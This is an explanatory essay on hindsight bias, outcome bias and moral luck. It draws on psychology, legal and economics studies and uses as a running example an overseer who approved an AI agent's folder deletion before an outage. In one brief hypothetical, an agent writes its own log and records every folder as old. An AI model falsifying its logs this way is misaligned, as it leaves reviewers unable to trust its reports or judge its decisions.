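Of these tasks, guessing what other people thought is the closest to reviewing a decision. It was also the better-controlled test. In the other test, where students tried to ignore the ending, Fischhoff compared them with groups from his first experiment instead of randomly assigning students to both conditions.

Fischhoff thought the bias also keeps people from learning. If a failure looks obvious afterwards, a reviewer can blame whoever missed it and sees no reason to change how the organization estimates risk. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back on the 1975 paper, warns that people who see no surprises in the past could face many in the future.

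### How large the effect is

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending. With 890 people, the average effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.60. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, in which people judged how likely a scientific finding was to recur if researchers ran the study again. With 608 people, the average effect size was 0.40.

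Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, got a different result when they repeated the experiment on ignoring the ending in Brazil. Their preregistered replication, with 431 people, found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who didn't. Pooling all the comparisons gave a d of only 0.12. The confidence interval they report, 0.07 to 0.37, has its midpoint at 0.22, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

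FORRT, an open-science organization, runs an online atlas of replications that lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff (1975) and records two as failures. One is the Brazilian study. The other, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression and reported its result in almost the same words, so the two entries may describe the same data.

Averaged over many studies, the effect appears small or moderate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, found an average correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35, so the two findings are similar. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that someone who knows the result will give it a higher probability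 than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

The effect in reviews of outages may be smaller than this average. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions than for real events and case histories, and for neutral results than for good or bad ones. Effects were about as large in studies that tried to reduce the bias as in studies that didn't.

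A small average effect can still matter when people have to make a yes-or-no decision. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might lead at most 7% to 27% of people to decide differently, and could affect nobody's decision. The estimate depended on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the result.

Some researchers now think they overestimated how general the bias is. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results had been. Scientists who had written down their predictions beforehand gave about the same answers as everyone else. If hindsight makes results feel expected, those scientists should have been less prone to that feeling. The scientists reported only how expected the results felt, so the study can't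 show whether they had really expected them.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three components. One of them, memory distortion, means misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Researchers measure it with a memory design, in which they record people's forecasts and ask them to recall those forecasts after the result. Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth did this with President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the visits, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

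Inevitability is the belief that the result had to happen. Researchers can measure it without an earlier forecast by comparing people who know the result with people who don't. In what Roese and Vohs call the hypothetical design, those who know the result answer as if they didn't. A memory design also works if the question is about the event itself, and researchers sometimes ask people directly whether any other result was possible.

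Foreseeability is the belief that one could have predicted the result, as in "I knew it would happen." Researchers measure it by asking people to rate statements, such as that a stock's performance was easy to predict when they bought it.

A reviewer who never made a forecast cannot misremember one. The overseer, however, may sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts about a deletion, unless the system recorded an estimate at the time.

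In one sense the failure was inevitable, because a running service depended on the deleted folder. The reviewer still has to judge whether the overseer could have known that. People can sometimes separate the two questions. Blank and Steffen Nestler reported in 2006 that people saw the failure of Leipzig's bid for the Olympics as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

Foreseeability therefore matters most to a reviewer, though Roese and Vohs define it slightly differently. They mean a person's belief about their own ability to predict a result, whereas a reviewer has to decide what somebody else should have predicted. Fischhoff's experiment on guessing other students' answers suggests that people make much the same error in both cases. Roese and Vohs also expect that believing a result was foreseeable makes it seem inevitable, but not that believing it was inevitable makes it seem foreseeable.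 They call the evidence for these connections sparse.

### Two routes from a result to a grade

Hindsight bias can make a reviewer grade a sound decision as unsound even when the rest of their reasoning is correct. Suppose an overseer approves the deletion of an old folder and a service breaks. The chance of failure was 5% at the time, which gave the deletion an expected value of +0.45. A reviewer who knows about the outage reads the same log and estimates the chance at 20%. That lowers the expected value to -1.2, so the reviewer grades the approval as unsound. Reminding the reviewer to judge the decision and not the result would change nothing, because they are already trying to do that.

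An increase from 5% to 20% is large but plausible. Fischhoff's least likely ending was for a therapy patient called George. Students who read no ending gave it an average probability of 6.3%. Those who read that it had happened gave it 12.3%, and a separate group who read this and tried to ignore it gave it 19.6%.

A much smaller increase is enough to change the grade, because deletion breaks even at a 9.1% chance of failure. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling people an ending multiplied the odds they gave it by 1.96 on average. The same multiplication would raise a 5% estimate to about 9.4%, just above the break-even point.

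Deletions with a very low risk would keep their good grade. Deleting a folder with a 1% risk, for example, would look riskier than it was but still sound. If hindsight multiplies the odds of failure by 1.96, it changes the grade only when the real chance of failure was between about 4.9% and 9.1%. If the error is large enough to turn 5% into 20%, that range widens to between about 2.1% and 9.1%.

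Hindsight bias changes a reviewer's grade by changing their estimate of how likely the failure was. Outcome bias can also affect the grade directly. A reviewer may accept that the chance of failure was 5% and still mark the approval down because the service broke.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to separate the two routes in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In the first experiment, a strawberry farmer called Ms. Russel houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She believes there will be no flood this year and spends the flood-protection money on the workers' kitchens. Some participants read that the river stayed low, while others read that a downpour "that nobody saw coming" flooded the houses and killed a worker and his two children.

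Despite that phrase, participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and that Ms. Russel had had less reason to rule it out. They also considered her more negligent, blamed her more and thought she deserved more punishment. Differences in how foreseeable and negligent her mistake seemed could statistically account for nearly all of the effect on blame, but left about two thirds of the effect on punishment unexplained.

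This kind of analysis can't establish what caused what. Participants answered the probability questions before the blame questions, but someone who already blamed Ms. Russel after reading the story could have picked a probability to match.

A later experiment is more informative because it controlled the probability by telling participants that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. Their judgments of probability and negligence no longer differed significantly between the two endings, but they still blamed and punished Ms. Russel more after a flood. The effect on blame fell from a d of 0.70 in the first experiment to 0.38, and the effect on punishment fell from 1.18 to 0.63. So hindsight seems to have produced about half of each effect, which for blame is less than the statistical analysis suggested.

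More than half of the participants still put the chance above 5%. But their estimates were about equally high after both endings, so the overestimates can't explain why the blame differed.

When people can see that the question is whether a result should change a probability, most say it shouldn't. Kneer and Skoczeń had another 84 people compare two farmers who made the same choice, but only one had a flood. About 80% gave both farmers the same probability, within five points, but only 49% gave them the same punishment. By the standards people apply in a direct comparison, then, the effect on probability is a mistake, but many people would defend the effect on punishment.

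### Judging a flood precaution before and after the flood

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether someone was negligent. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a person is negligent if a precaution they didn't take would have cost less than the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The court has to use the probability as it appeared before the accident.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can do this. They had 76 Stanford students listen to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge in winter and cause a flood. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

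Some students acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors. They heard nearly the same testimony, but also learned that the city had not hired anyone and that a barge had become stuck under the bridge in the first winter, causing a flood. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

Only 24% of the committee members wanted to hire the operator, but 57% of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few participants, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 11 to 54 percentage points. The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have turned out, but they found the city liable about as often as the rest.

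The verdicts changed much more than the estimates of probability. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates separately for participants who favored the precaution and those who didn't. Combining them gives an average of about 9.1% for the committee and 12.9% for the jurors. This difference of less than four percentage points was enough to change many verdicts because the averages were on either side of the 10% threshold.

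Most of the committee concluded that the chance of a flood was below 10%, which was probably right if a flood required both high water and something stuck under the bridge. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years, and never as high as the bridge. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people might underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, so the committee may have been wrong too.

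Other features of the experiment could have contributed to the difference. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, is about blame, and the jurors received no instructions about the burden of proof. Some jurors may have first decided that the city was liable and then chosen a number above 10% to fit.

Actual court cases are harder to interpret. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, thinks hindsight bias contributed to the verdict. An appeals court cleared the scientists in 2014. But the trial judge had faulted the group for assessing the risk superficially, not for failing to predict the earthquake, and a superficial assessment would have been a fault even if no earthquake had followed. We can't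 test whether the judge would still have found that fault without the earthquake.

### Why it happens, and when it reverses

One explanation is that when people can't recall what they thought before learning a result, they reconstruct it from what they know now. Someone who once guessed the height of the Eiffel Tower, and has since learned that it is 300 meters, will tend to remember a guess closer to 300 than the one they made. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, mention two computational models of this process. In SARA, learning the answer makes matching facts easier to retrieve. In RAFT, people use the answer to update what they believe about related facts, then reconstruct their guess from those updated beliefs.

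Hindsight bias may be partly a side effect of learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which people misremembered their estimates even when they had learned only the correct values for other, similar objects. Their estimates for new objects also improved.

People misremember their forecasts because they rebuild the memory, but a reviewer who never made a forecast can still be biased. Roese and Vohs think the feeling that a result was inevitable comes mainly from sense-making, the search for an explanation of what happened. Once people have a coherent story about the causes, they find it hard to imagine another ending. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backward, which can hide the places where someone starting from the entrance would get lost. People may also take the ease of finding an explanation as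 a sign that the result was likely.

Motives may matter as well. People like to think that the world is predictable and that they are good at predicting it. Someone responsible for a failure has the opposite incentive, to believe that nobody could have seen it coming. After an outage, the overseer who approved the deletion might underestimate how foreseeable the outage was, while the reviewer might overestimate it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham concluded from their meta-analysis that motives are probably not the main cause.

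Surprise can strengthen the bias or weaken it. In 1990 David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir reported a reversal, in which people who had experienced a very surprising result judged it less foreseeable than did people who did not know about it. Later studies had mixed results. According to Roese and Vohs, a surprising result increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation for it.

This could make the timing of a review matter. If an overseer approves deleting an old folder and the deletion breaks a service, a reviewer an hour later, when nobody understands why it broke, might readily accept that the overseer could not have known. A week later, if engineers have traced the failure to a forgotten setting, the same approval could look careless.

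Hindsight bias can also spread through written accounts. *I knew it all along*, a dissertation based on four studies, found that authors with more hindsight bias write more distorted accounts of an event, and that reading a distorted account can increase the reader's bias. A reviewer who learns about the outage from the engineers' report may therefore pick up their bias.

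## When a result is fair evidence about a decision

Reviewers should sometimes consider results. A patient choosing a surgeon has good reason to ask how earlier operations went, and a company whose agent breaks three services in a week has good reason to suspect the agent. The experiments on outcome bias deliberately made the result irrelevant by giving people all the facts the decision maker had. Outside an experiment, reviewers have to work out whether the result is relevant.

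The argument for ignoring results has five premises:

- The quality of a decision depends only on decision-time information.
- The result was not part of that information.
- The reviewer has all of that information.
- The reviewer can work out from it how good the decision was.
- A grade should reflect the quality of the decision and nothing else.

If all five are true, the result should not change the grade.

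Baron and Hershey argue that a decision's quality depends only on the information available when it was made. They base this on what people can learn from a review. Nobody can follow advice that depends on a result that hasn't happened yet, so an outcome by itself can't improve a decision "unless the decision maker is clairvoyant". People sometimes use another standard, under which the right choice is the one that turned out best. An engineer who calls a deletion a mistake after an outage may only mean that everyone would be better off if the folder were still there, which is true but couldn't have helped the agent choose.

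The result comes after the decision, so the agent couldn't have known it when deciding. If an investigation reveals a fact that the agent could easily have found, missing it counts against the agent, but it would count just as much if the service had kept running.

Even when the log is complete, a result can help a reviewer who is less capable than the agent and can't judge the decision directly. The top players who took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder could see the whole board. For someone who can't calculate as far ahead as the program, the eventual win is some evidence that the move was good, although AlphaGo might have won in spite of it.

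### How much one failure should count

The more common reason to consider a result is that the reviewer doesn't have all the information. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost can reasonably start by assuming that somebody made a bad decision. They think results are most useful when the decision maker knew much more than the reviewer does, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead.

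Four years later, in *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) criticized studies that had found people judging by results but had not shown that this was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of the fallacy called affirming the consequent. He added that researchers can study judgment by results without deciding whether it is a bias.

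It is a fallacy to reason that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained. A probabilistic version is that bad decisions tend to end badly, this decision ended badly, and so it was probably a bad decision. Whether that reasoning is a mistake depends on how common bad decisions are and how much more often they end badly than good ones do.

Suppose the log shows that the agent deleted a folder, but not when anyone last opened it. The reviewer knows from experience that 80% of this agent's deletions are sound, with a 5% chance of failure, and 20% are unsound, with a 20% chance of failure. Out of 1,000 deletions, the reviewer should expect the following:

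| Deletions | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| The 80 that fail | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| The 920 that succeed | 760 | 160 | 83% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer for a single failure:

P(sound | failure) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.50

One failure therefore lowers the probability that the deletion was sound from 0.80 to 0.50, while one success raises it only to about 0.83. Failures count for more because they are four times as common after unsound deletions as after sound ones, whereas successes are only 1.19 times as common after sound deletions as after unsound ones. If an agent always makes the same kind of decision, it takes about eight successes to offset one failure. Baron and Hershey mention that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry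 into policies that turned out well, and this difference gives some support to that habit.

Lipshitz's objection is correct when someone concludes that a decision was probably bad because it ended badly. Here the failed deletion is as likely to have been sound as unsound, and if 95% of the agent's deletions were sound, a failed one would still have an 83% chance of being sound. But it is not a fallacy to think the decision is more likely to have been bad than it seemed before the failure, as long as unsound decisions fail more often than sound ones. Lipshitz's other point is easier to accept. A manager who fires people after failures changes their lives whether or not the manager is reasoning well, and researchers can study how often managers do this.

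A fair reviewer with an incomplete log can give the same pattern of grades as a biased one. Suppose the grade is the reviewer's best estimate of the deletion's expected value, which is +0.45 if the deletion was sound and -1.2 if it was unsound. Before learning the result, the reviewer estimates 0.12. The estimate rises to 0.16 after a success and falls to -0.375 after a failure. An experimenter who saw only the grades would find a large gap between successes and failures, even though the reviewer made no mistake.

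The gap should disappear when the log includes the date, because the reviewer then doesn't need the result to know whether the deletion was sound.

Most logs are only partly reliable. Suppose the log gives the folder's age but is wrong 10% of the time. If the folder is logged as old, the deletion has a 97% chance of being sound, and a failure lowers that to 90%. The failure still matters, but much less than without the log. If the agent writes the log itself and records every folder as old, the log is worthless, and a failure should again lower the probability from 80% to 50%.

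A result is evidence only of faults that change the chance of failure. Suppose the agent deleted an old folder without considering moving it to cheap storage, which would have been better. The decision was unsound, but deletion had the same 5% chance of failure as when it was the best option. Neither a failure nor a success should therefore change how likely the reviewer thinks this oversight is.

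### The same rule in contracts

The economist Bengt Hölmström proved a closely related rule in his 1979 paper *Moral Hazard and Observability*. In his model, an employer can see how much a worker produces, which depends partly on luck, but not how hard the worker tries. Tying pay to output gives the worker a reason to try but exposes them to bad luck, so a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay. Hölmström asked when the employer should also base pay on another measure.

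His answer, the informativeness principle, is that an additional measure is worth using only if it provides information about effort that the existing measures don't. If x stands for the existing measures, y for the additional one and a for the worker's effort, y is useless when

P(y | x, a) = P(y | x) for every level of effort a

That is, once the employer knows x, the probability of y is the same however hard the worker tried. To apply the rule to a review, let x be the log, y the result and a the quality of the decision. If the log is complete, also knowing the quality of the decision would not help predict the result, so the result should not affect the grade.

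The principle can also justify using facts unrelated to the decision maker. Suppose the data center lost power on the day of the deletion. The power cut is no evidence about the agent's care, but it could also explain the broken service, so a reviewer who knows about it should hold the failure against the agent less, or not at all.

Paying people is different from judging their decisions, though. In Hölmström's model, the employer can predict how hard the worker will try because the contract makes that level of effort the worker's best choice. Pay still has to depend on output, or the worker would have no reason to make the effort. A penalty for failure can therefore be useful even if nobody learns anything from the failure.

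### Learning about the odds

So far the reviewer has known how often each kind of deletion fails. When nobody is sure of the failure rate, a result can also be evidence of how risky such decisions are. In Baron and Hershey's mystery deck, likewise, the first card was evidence about the next draw. They point out that such learning helps only with later decisions of the same kind, not with the one already made.

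Suppose nobody knows exactly how often deleting old folders causes a failure. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The average estimate of the failure rate is a / (a + b), so Beta(1, 19) gives 1/20, or 5%. Each failure adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b.

The expected value of a deletion is 1 - 11p, so if p is uncertain, only its average matters for a single decision. The first deletion is sound, with an expected value of +0.45. If it fails, the distribution of p becomes Beta(2, 19), and its average rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%, just above the break-even chance of 9.1%. Deleting another identical folder then has an expected value of about -0.05, so the agent should leave that folder alone.

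So an agent can have made no mistake even if it should not do the same thing again. After reviewing an outage, a team may conclude that old folders are riskier than anyone thought and change its rules. If the team also lowers the grade for the first deletion, it is judging the agent's decision by a risk estimate that the agent did not have at the time.

A failure should change the estimate less when there was more evidence to begin with. Beta(10, 190) also has an average of 5%, but it represents about ten times as much evidence. One failure raises its average only to about 5.5%, so the agent should keep deleting old folders.

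An agent that stops deleting folders after one failure may never find out whether it was unlucky. With the weaker evidence, two successes would bring the estimate back below the break-even chance, but the agent won't see them if it has stopped deleting. It could look for evidence elsewhere, such as by asking other teams about their deletions. Where cheap storage is available, it could move a folder there for a month to find out whether anyone needs it, at a cost of 1 instead of 10.

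People who grade decisions by their results don't necessarily treat those results as evidence about the odds. *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* (Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 121 people read about a social worker who did not report the parents of a child with a broken arm. Some read that the parents were abusive, others that they were not. The result changed how participants rated the decision, but not by changing how likely they thought abuse was or how sure they thought a social worker should be before reporting. If they had treated the result as evidence about the odds, their estimates of the likelihood of abuse should have accounted for at least part of the effect. With so few participants, though, the researchers could have missed a small effect of this kind.

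People also have trouble judging how often a bad method would succeed by luck. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, studied 1,387 people in China and the United States, using tasks with a known chance of success. For example, a guess at the sex of an unborn child is right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how often guessing would succeed, and some who knew the right figure ignored it. Similarly, a reviewer who forgets that 80% of unsound deletions succeed will give the agent too much credit for a success.

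### When great success is weak evidence

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in a 2012 paper that the person with the best results is not always likely to be the most skilled. A Warwick Business School article about Liu's work gives the example of Bill Gates. He went to one of only about 50 American schools that had a computer, and his mother served on a charity's board with the chairman of IBM. IBM later gave Microsoft a contract that helped make its software hard to replace. Liu does not deny Gates's talent, but he thinks these circumstances probably mattered more than talent and effort in making Gates's success so extreme.

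One reason is that extreme results come mostly from settings where luck matters most. Suppose traders' skill follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half work in a steady market, where luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to their results, and half work in a wild market, where the error has a standard deviation of 3. A reviewer sees each trader's result but not which market the trader works in.

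| Result | Chance that the trader was in the wild market | Best estimate of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

In the steady market, the best estimate of a trader's skill is 0.8 times the result, but in the wild market it is only 0.1 times the result. A reviewer who doesn't know which market the trader was in should think the wild market more likely as results become more extreme, so the estimate falls from 0.78 for a result of 2 to 0.43 for a result of 4. It rises again slowly for results above 4. If the reviewer knew the market, a better result would always be a sign of more skill.

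Liu therefore recommends learning from the second best, whose circumstances were probably less unusual. Even with clear feedback and an incentive to be accurate, 58% of observers in his research assumed that the most successful people were the most skilled when they clearly weren't.

Success can also be a sign of bad decisions if people reach the top by taking more risk, which Liu suspects is true of some star traders. Suppose each agent finds ten old folders and ten recent ones every week. An agent that deletes only the old ones can score at most +10, which it does in about 60% of weeks. An agent that deletes all twenty scores +20 in about 6% of weeks. A company that ranks agents by their best week would put the reckless agent first, even though scoring +20 requires ten unsound deletions.

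### Moral luck

The remaining premise, that a grade should reflect only the quality of the decision, is reasonable if the grade is meant to measure how well someone chose. But people also use reviews to decide whom to blame, whom to punish and who should pay for the damage, and it is less obvious that results should not affect those judgments.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery describe two drunk drivers, Sally and John. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, while John gets home without incident. Many philosophers have assumed that people blame Sally more. But people also tend to accept that we can judge someone morally only for what depends on factors under their control, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle. Neither driver controlled whether a child would be there.

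Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict famous in articles from 1976 and 1979. Williams later wrote that he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction. His main example was a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in Tahiti. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know in advance whether he will succeed. Nagel pointed out that people don't fully control their temperament or the situations they face either, so if we set aside everything that depends on luck, there may be nothing left to judge.

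Someone who grades decisions by expected value would call the painter's choice in Williams's example a good or bad bet given his chance of success, whatever the result. They can still accept that success may change how he feels about the choice, or whether his family can forgive him. But Williams made the stronger claim that the justification itself depends on the result. Anyone who accepts that claim has to reject the premise that a decision's quality depends only on the information available when it was made.

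Kneer and Machery tested whether people judge lucky and unlucky agents differently. In one story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a bath while she answers the phone. When she comes back five minutes later, he has drowned in one version and is still standing where she left him in the other. In another story, a toymaker uses paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and does not test it. The paint is safe in one version, and three children die in the other.

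When each participant read only one version, the result affected judgments of both blame and punishment. For the mother, the effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. For the toymaker, they were 0.33 and 1.07. Other participants, 95 for the bath story and 320 for the toymaker, read both versions and judged the two people one after the other. Most of them gave both people the same rating:

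| Judgment | Same rating for both mothers | Same rating for both toymakers |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 87% | 83% |
| How permissible the action was | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment the person deserved | 64% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle about blame doesn't arise, because most people don't think luck should affect blame. The evidence is weaker in Kneer and Skoczeń's similar comparison, which used the flooded farm. Most participants blamed both farmers equally, but the average difference in blame was still moderate (d = 0.49).

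A philosopher could also reply that the puzzle is about how people actually blame each other, not how they answer a survey that shows both cases side by side. Participants who see both cases can easily guess that the researchers are testing their consistency. Kneer and Machery accept that everyday life is more like the experiments that show each participant only one case, since people rarely get to compare an accident with an identical case in which nothing went wrong. Their results suggest that many people who blame the unlucky person more are breaking a rule they believe in.

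Researchers disagree about whether people judge blame more as they judge wrongness or as they judge punishment. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which judgments of wrongness depended mainly on what a person wanted and believed, while blame and punishment depended much more on the harm. In Kneer and Machery's experiments, judgments of blame were similar to judgments of wrongness. The wording may explain some of the difference, because Cushman asked about "blame" and the later studies asked how "blameworthy" someone was. "Blame" could refer to something people do in response to harm, and "blameworthy" to what a person deserves.

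### Reasons to punish harm

Harm can be a sign of negligence that nobody saw. Baron and Hershey think it makes sense in general to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because it is hard to find out what those people knew. The same reasoning lowered the probability that a deletion was sound from 0.80 to 0.50, so it no longer applies when the reviewer has a complete record.

Results may affect blame largely because people infer negligence from them. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people blamed someone more for an accident with a worse result mainly because they thought the person had been more negligent. *They should have known better* reports that people often assume negligence when a story doesn't mention it, and concludes that researchers have often overestimated the effect of results themselves. In the experiments by Nobes et al., however, people usually chose severe punishment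 only if the person seemed negligent and the result was also bad.

Nobes et al. ask whether people infer negligence from a bad result because of hindsight bias or because they learn from it rationally. In Kneer and Machery's bath story, participants' average estimate of the chance of an accident was 59% when the child drowned and 47% when he didn't. This gap is not necessarily a mistake. If participants' earlier opinion counted for about as much as eight similar cases, updating a beta distribution on one new result would produce a gap of that size.

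Kneer and Skoczeń treat the side-by-side comparison as evidence against the rational explanation, because about 80% of their participants gave both farmers nearly the same probability of a flood. But if the two farms are identical, someone who learns rationally should also give the same estimate for both, because the flood at one farm and the dry season at the other are evidence about the same risk. So the comparison can't distinguish hindsight bias from rational learning about the odds. Fischhoff's experiments are better evidence of bias, because he asked participants what people who didn't know the outcome would have thought.

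In either case, a higher estimate of the risk doesn't show that the person was more negligent, because negligence depends on the risk as it appeared beforehand. A drowning may give readers good reason to think leaving a toddler beside a bath is more dangerous than they had believed, but the mother did not have that evidence when she went to answer the phone.

Making people pay for harm can deter bad decisions and compensate those harmed, even when everything about the decision is known. Suppose a company's agent manages a customer's storage, and the company keeps the gain of 1 from each successful deletion but has to pay the customer 10 for each failure. On average, the company makes money only from deletions with less than a 9.1% chance of failure, so it has a reason to make its agent avoid riskier ones. The customer is compensated for the outage, and no court has to estimate the odds. The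 payment doesn't imply that the deletion was a bad decision.

Baron and Hershey suggest another reason, that a general rule of punishing worse harm more severely might set a clearer precedent for others. They compare this to the utilitarian argument for punishing an innocent person. The comparison shows why the rule is uncomfortable, since it would penalize someone who made a sound decision in order to give other people a simpler message.

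Penalties for harm can also make people too cautious. An engineer who would lose a bonus after an outage may fear one more than the company does. If the engineer counts a failure as a loss of 20 instead of 10, the break-even chance of failure falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. The engineer will then refuse to delete even old folders, which carry a 5% risk, although the company would gain 0.45 on average from each deletion.

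## Rewards and punishments that follow luck

Most of the experiments described so far asked people for opinions, which cost them nothing to give. Economists have studied whether people still judge by luck when they have to pay to punish someone, and how the people they judge respond.

### Punishing a worker for the roll of a die

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, designed a game in which an employer knew exactly how hard a worker had tried, so the result added no information. They recruited 266 students at two American universities to play 13 rounds, each with random, anonymous partners.

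The employer started a round with $7 and won another $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. There was always one winning number, and the worker, who started with $13, could buy the employer up to four more at 50 cents each. These purchases represented the worker's effort. The employer saw how many numbers the worker had bought and could then pay 25 cents for each dollar taken away from the worker, up to $4, but gained no money by doing so.

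Some employers saw the result of the die roll before deciding how much to take from their workers. They took roughly $1.50 after a loss and $0.50 after a win. Part of that gap reflects effort, because workers could make a win more likely by buying more numbers, and they bought about two on average. But among workers who had bought equally many numbers, employers still took 67 cents more after a loss than after a win. Each additional number bought reduced the amount taken by 36 cents, so bad luck cost a worker as much as buying 1.9 fewer numbers, or about 1.4 standard deviations of effort.

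When other employers had to decide before they saw the die, each number bought saved the worker 57 cents, 58% more than 36 cents. Brownback and Kuhn write in their introduction that punishment was twice as responsive to effort when luck was hidden, but their estimates don't support so large a difference. Even the 58% difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

The comparison also leaves out an indirect benefit of effort. Each number bought raised the chance of a win by one sixth, and where employers punished losses by an extra 67 cents, that saved the worker another 11 cents on average. The total saving was about 47 cents when employers saw the die and 57 cents when they didn't. Since a number cost 50 cents, a worker who cared only about money had a reason to buy numbers only if the employer couldn't see the die. Workers didn't know which kind of employer they had, so the experiment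 can't show whether they would have tried harder for one who couldn't see it.

Punishment changed how many numbers workers bought in the next round. Taking a dollar from someone who had bought fewer than four led them to buy 0.12 more, while taking a dollar from someone who had bought all four led them to buy about 0.2 fewer. An employer who punishes a loss after the worker has done everything possible is therefore likely to get less effort next time.

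### Who chooses to look at the result

Brownback and Kuhn let a third group of employers choose whether to see the die before deciding on a punishment. They would all learn the result at the end of the round anyway. Looking was free half the time, and otherwise the computer either charged or paid the employer 25 cents for it.

When looking at the result was free, nearly 90% of employers looked, and 30% looked even when they had to pay. Oddly, only 70% looked when the computer paid them to. Employers were also more likely to look when the worker had bought no numbers or all four, although effort gave the clearest reason to punish or not in those cases. Brownback and Kuhn suspect that employers were looking for a result to justify the punishment they had in mind. Some may simply have thought that results should count, as most participants did when Aiyer and colleagues asked them about the bypass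 operation.

Having the choice did not make these employers fairer. Each number a worker bought saved 7 cents, less than in either of the other groups.

Workers understood the problem better. In a fourth group, the worker saw the die and decided whether to show it to the employer, who then chose a punishment. Workers revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to show a win. Revealing a win reduced the punishment by about 44 cents. Revealing a loss made no clear difference, perhaps because employers who saw no result assumed it was a loss.

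### Judges with nothing at stake

An employer who has just lost $6 may be disappointed, or may resent a worker who now has more money. To test whether these feelings explain the bias, Brownback and Kuhn had 99 people online decide how much to punish workers in games between other people. These third parties had $3.50 each, less than either player, and paid 10 cents for each dollar they took from a worker.

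Third parties still took 28 cents more after a loss than after a win, and 20 cents less for each number the worker had bought. A loss therefore counted as much as buying 1.4 fewer numbers. Brownback and Kuhn describe this bias as equal to the employers', at 1.4 standard deviations of effort, but it is somewhat smaller when measured in numbers bought (1.4 for third parties, 1.9 for employers). Since third parties showed the bias too, disappointment and envy can't be the whole explanation. When third parties could choose whether to look at the die, 72% looked when it was free and 22% paid to look.

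Luck also affected what people believed about a worker's character. Another 100 people saw a worker's effort and result in one round and guessed how many numbers that worker had bought per round, on average, over all 13 rounds. They could earn $1 for a guess within 0.1 of the truth. Their guesses were 0.16 higher when the worker had been lucky, and 0.46 higher for each number they had seen the worker buy.

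Brownback and Kuhn take this as strong evidence that mistaken beliefs drive the bias, but such beliefs probably explain only part of it. Luck had the same weight as about a third of a number bought in guesses about effort, but the same weight as 1.4 numbers in third parties' punishments. If people punished unlucky workers only because they thought them lazier, luck should have had about the same weight in both.

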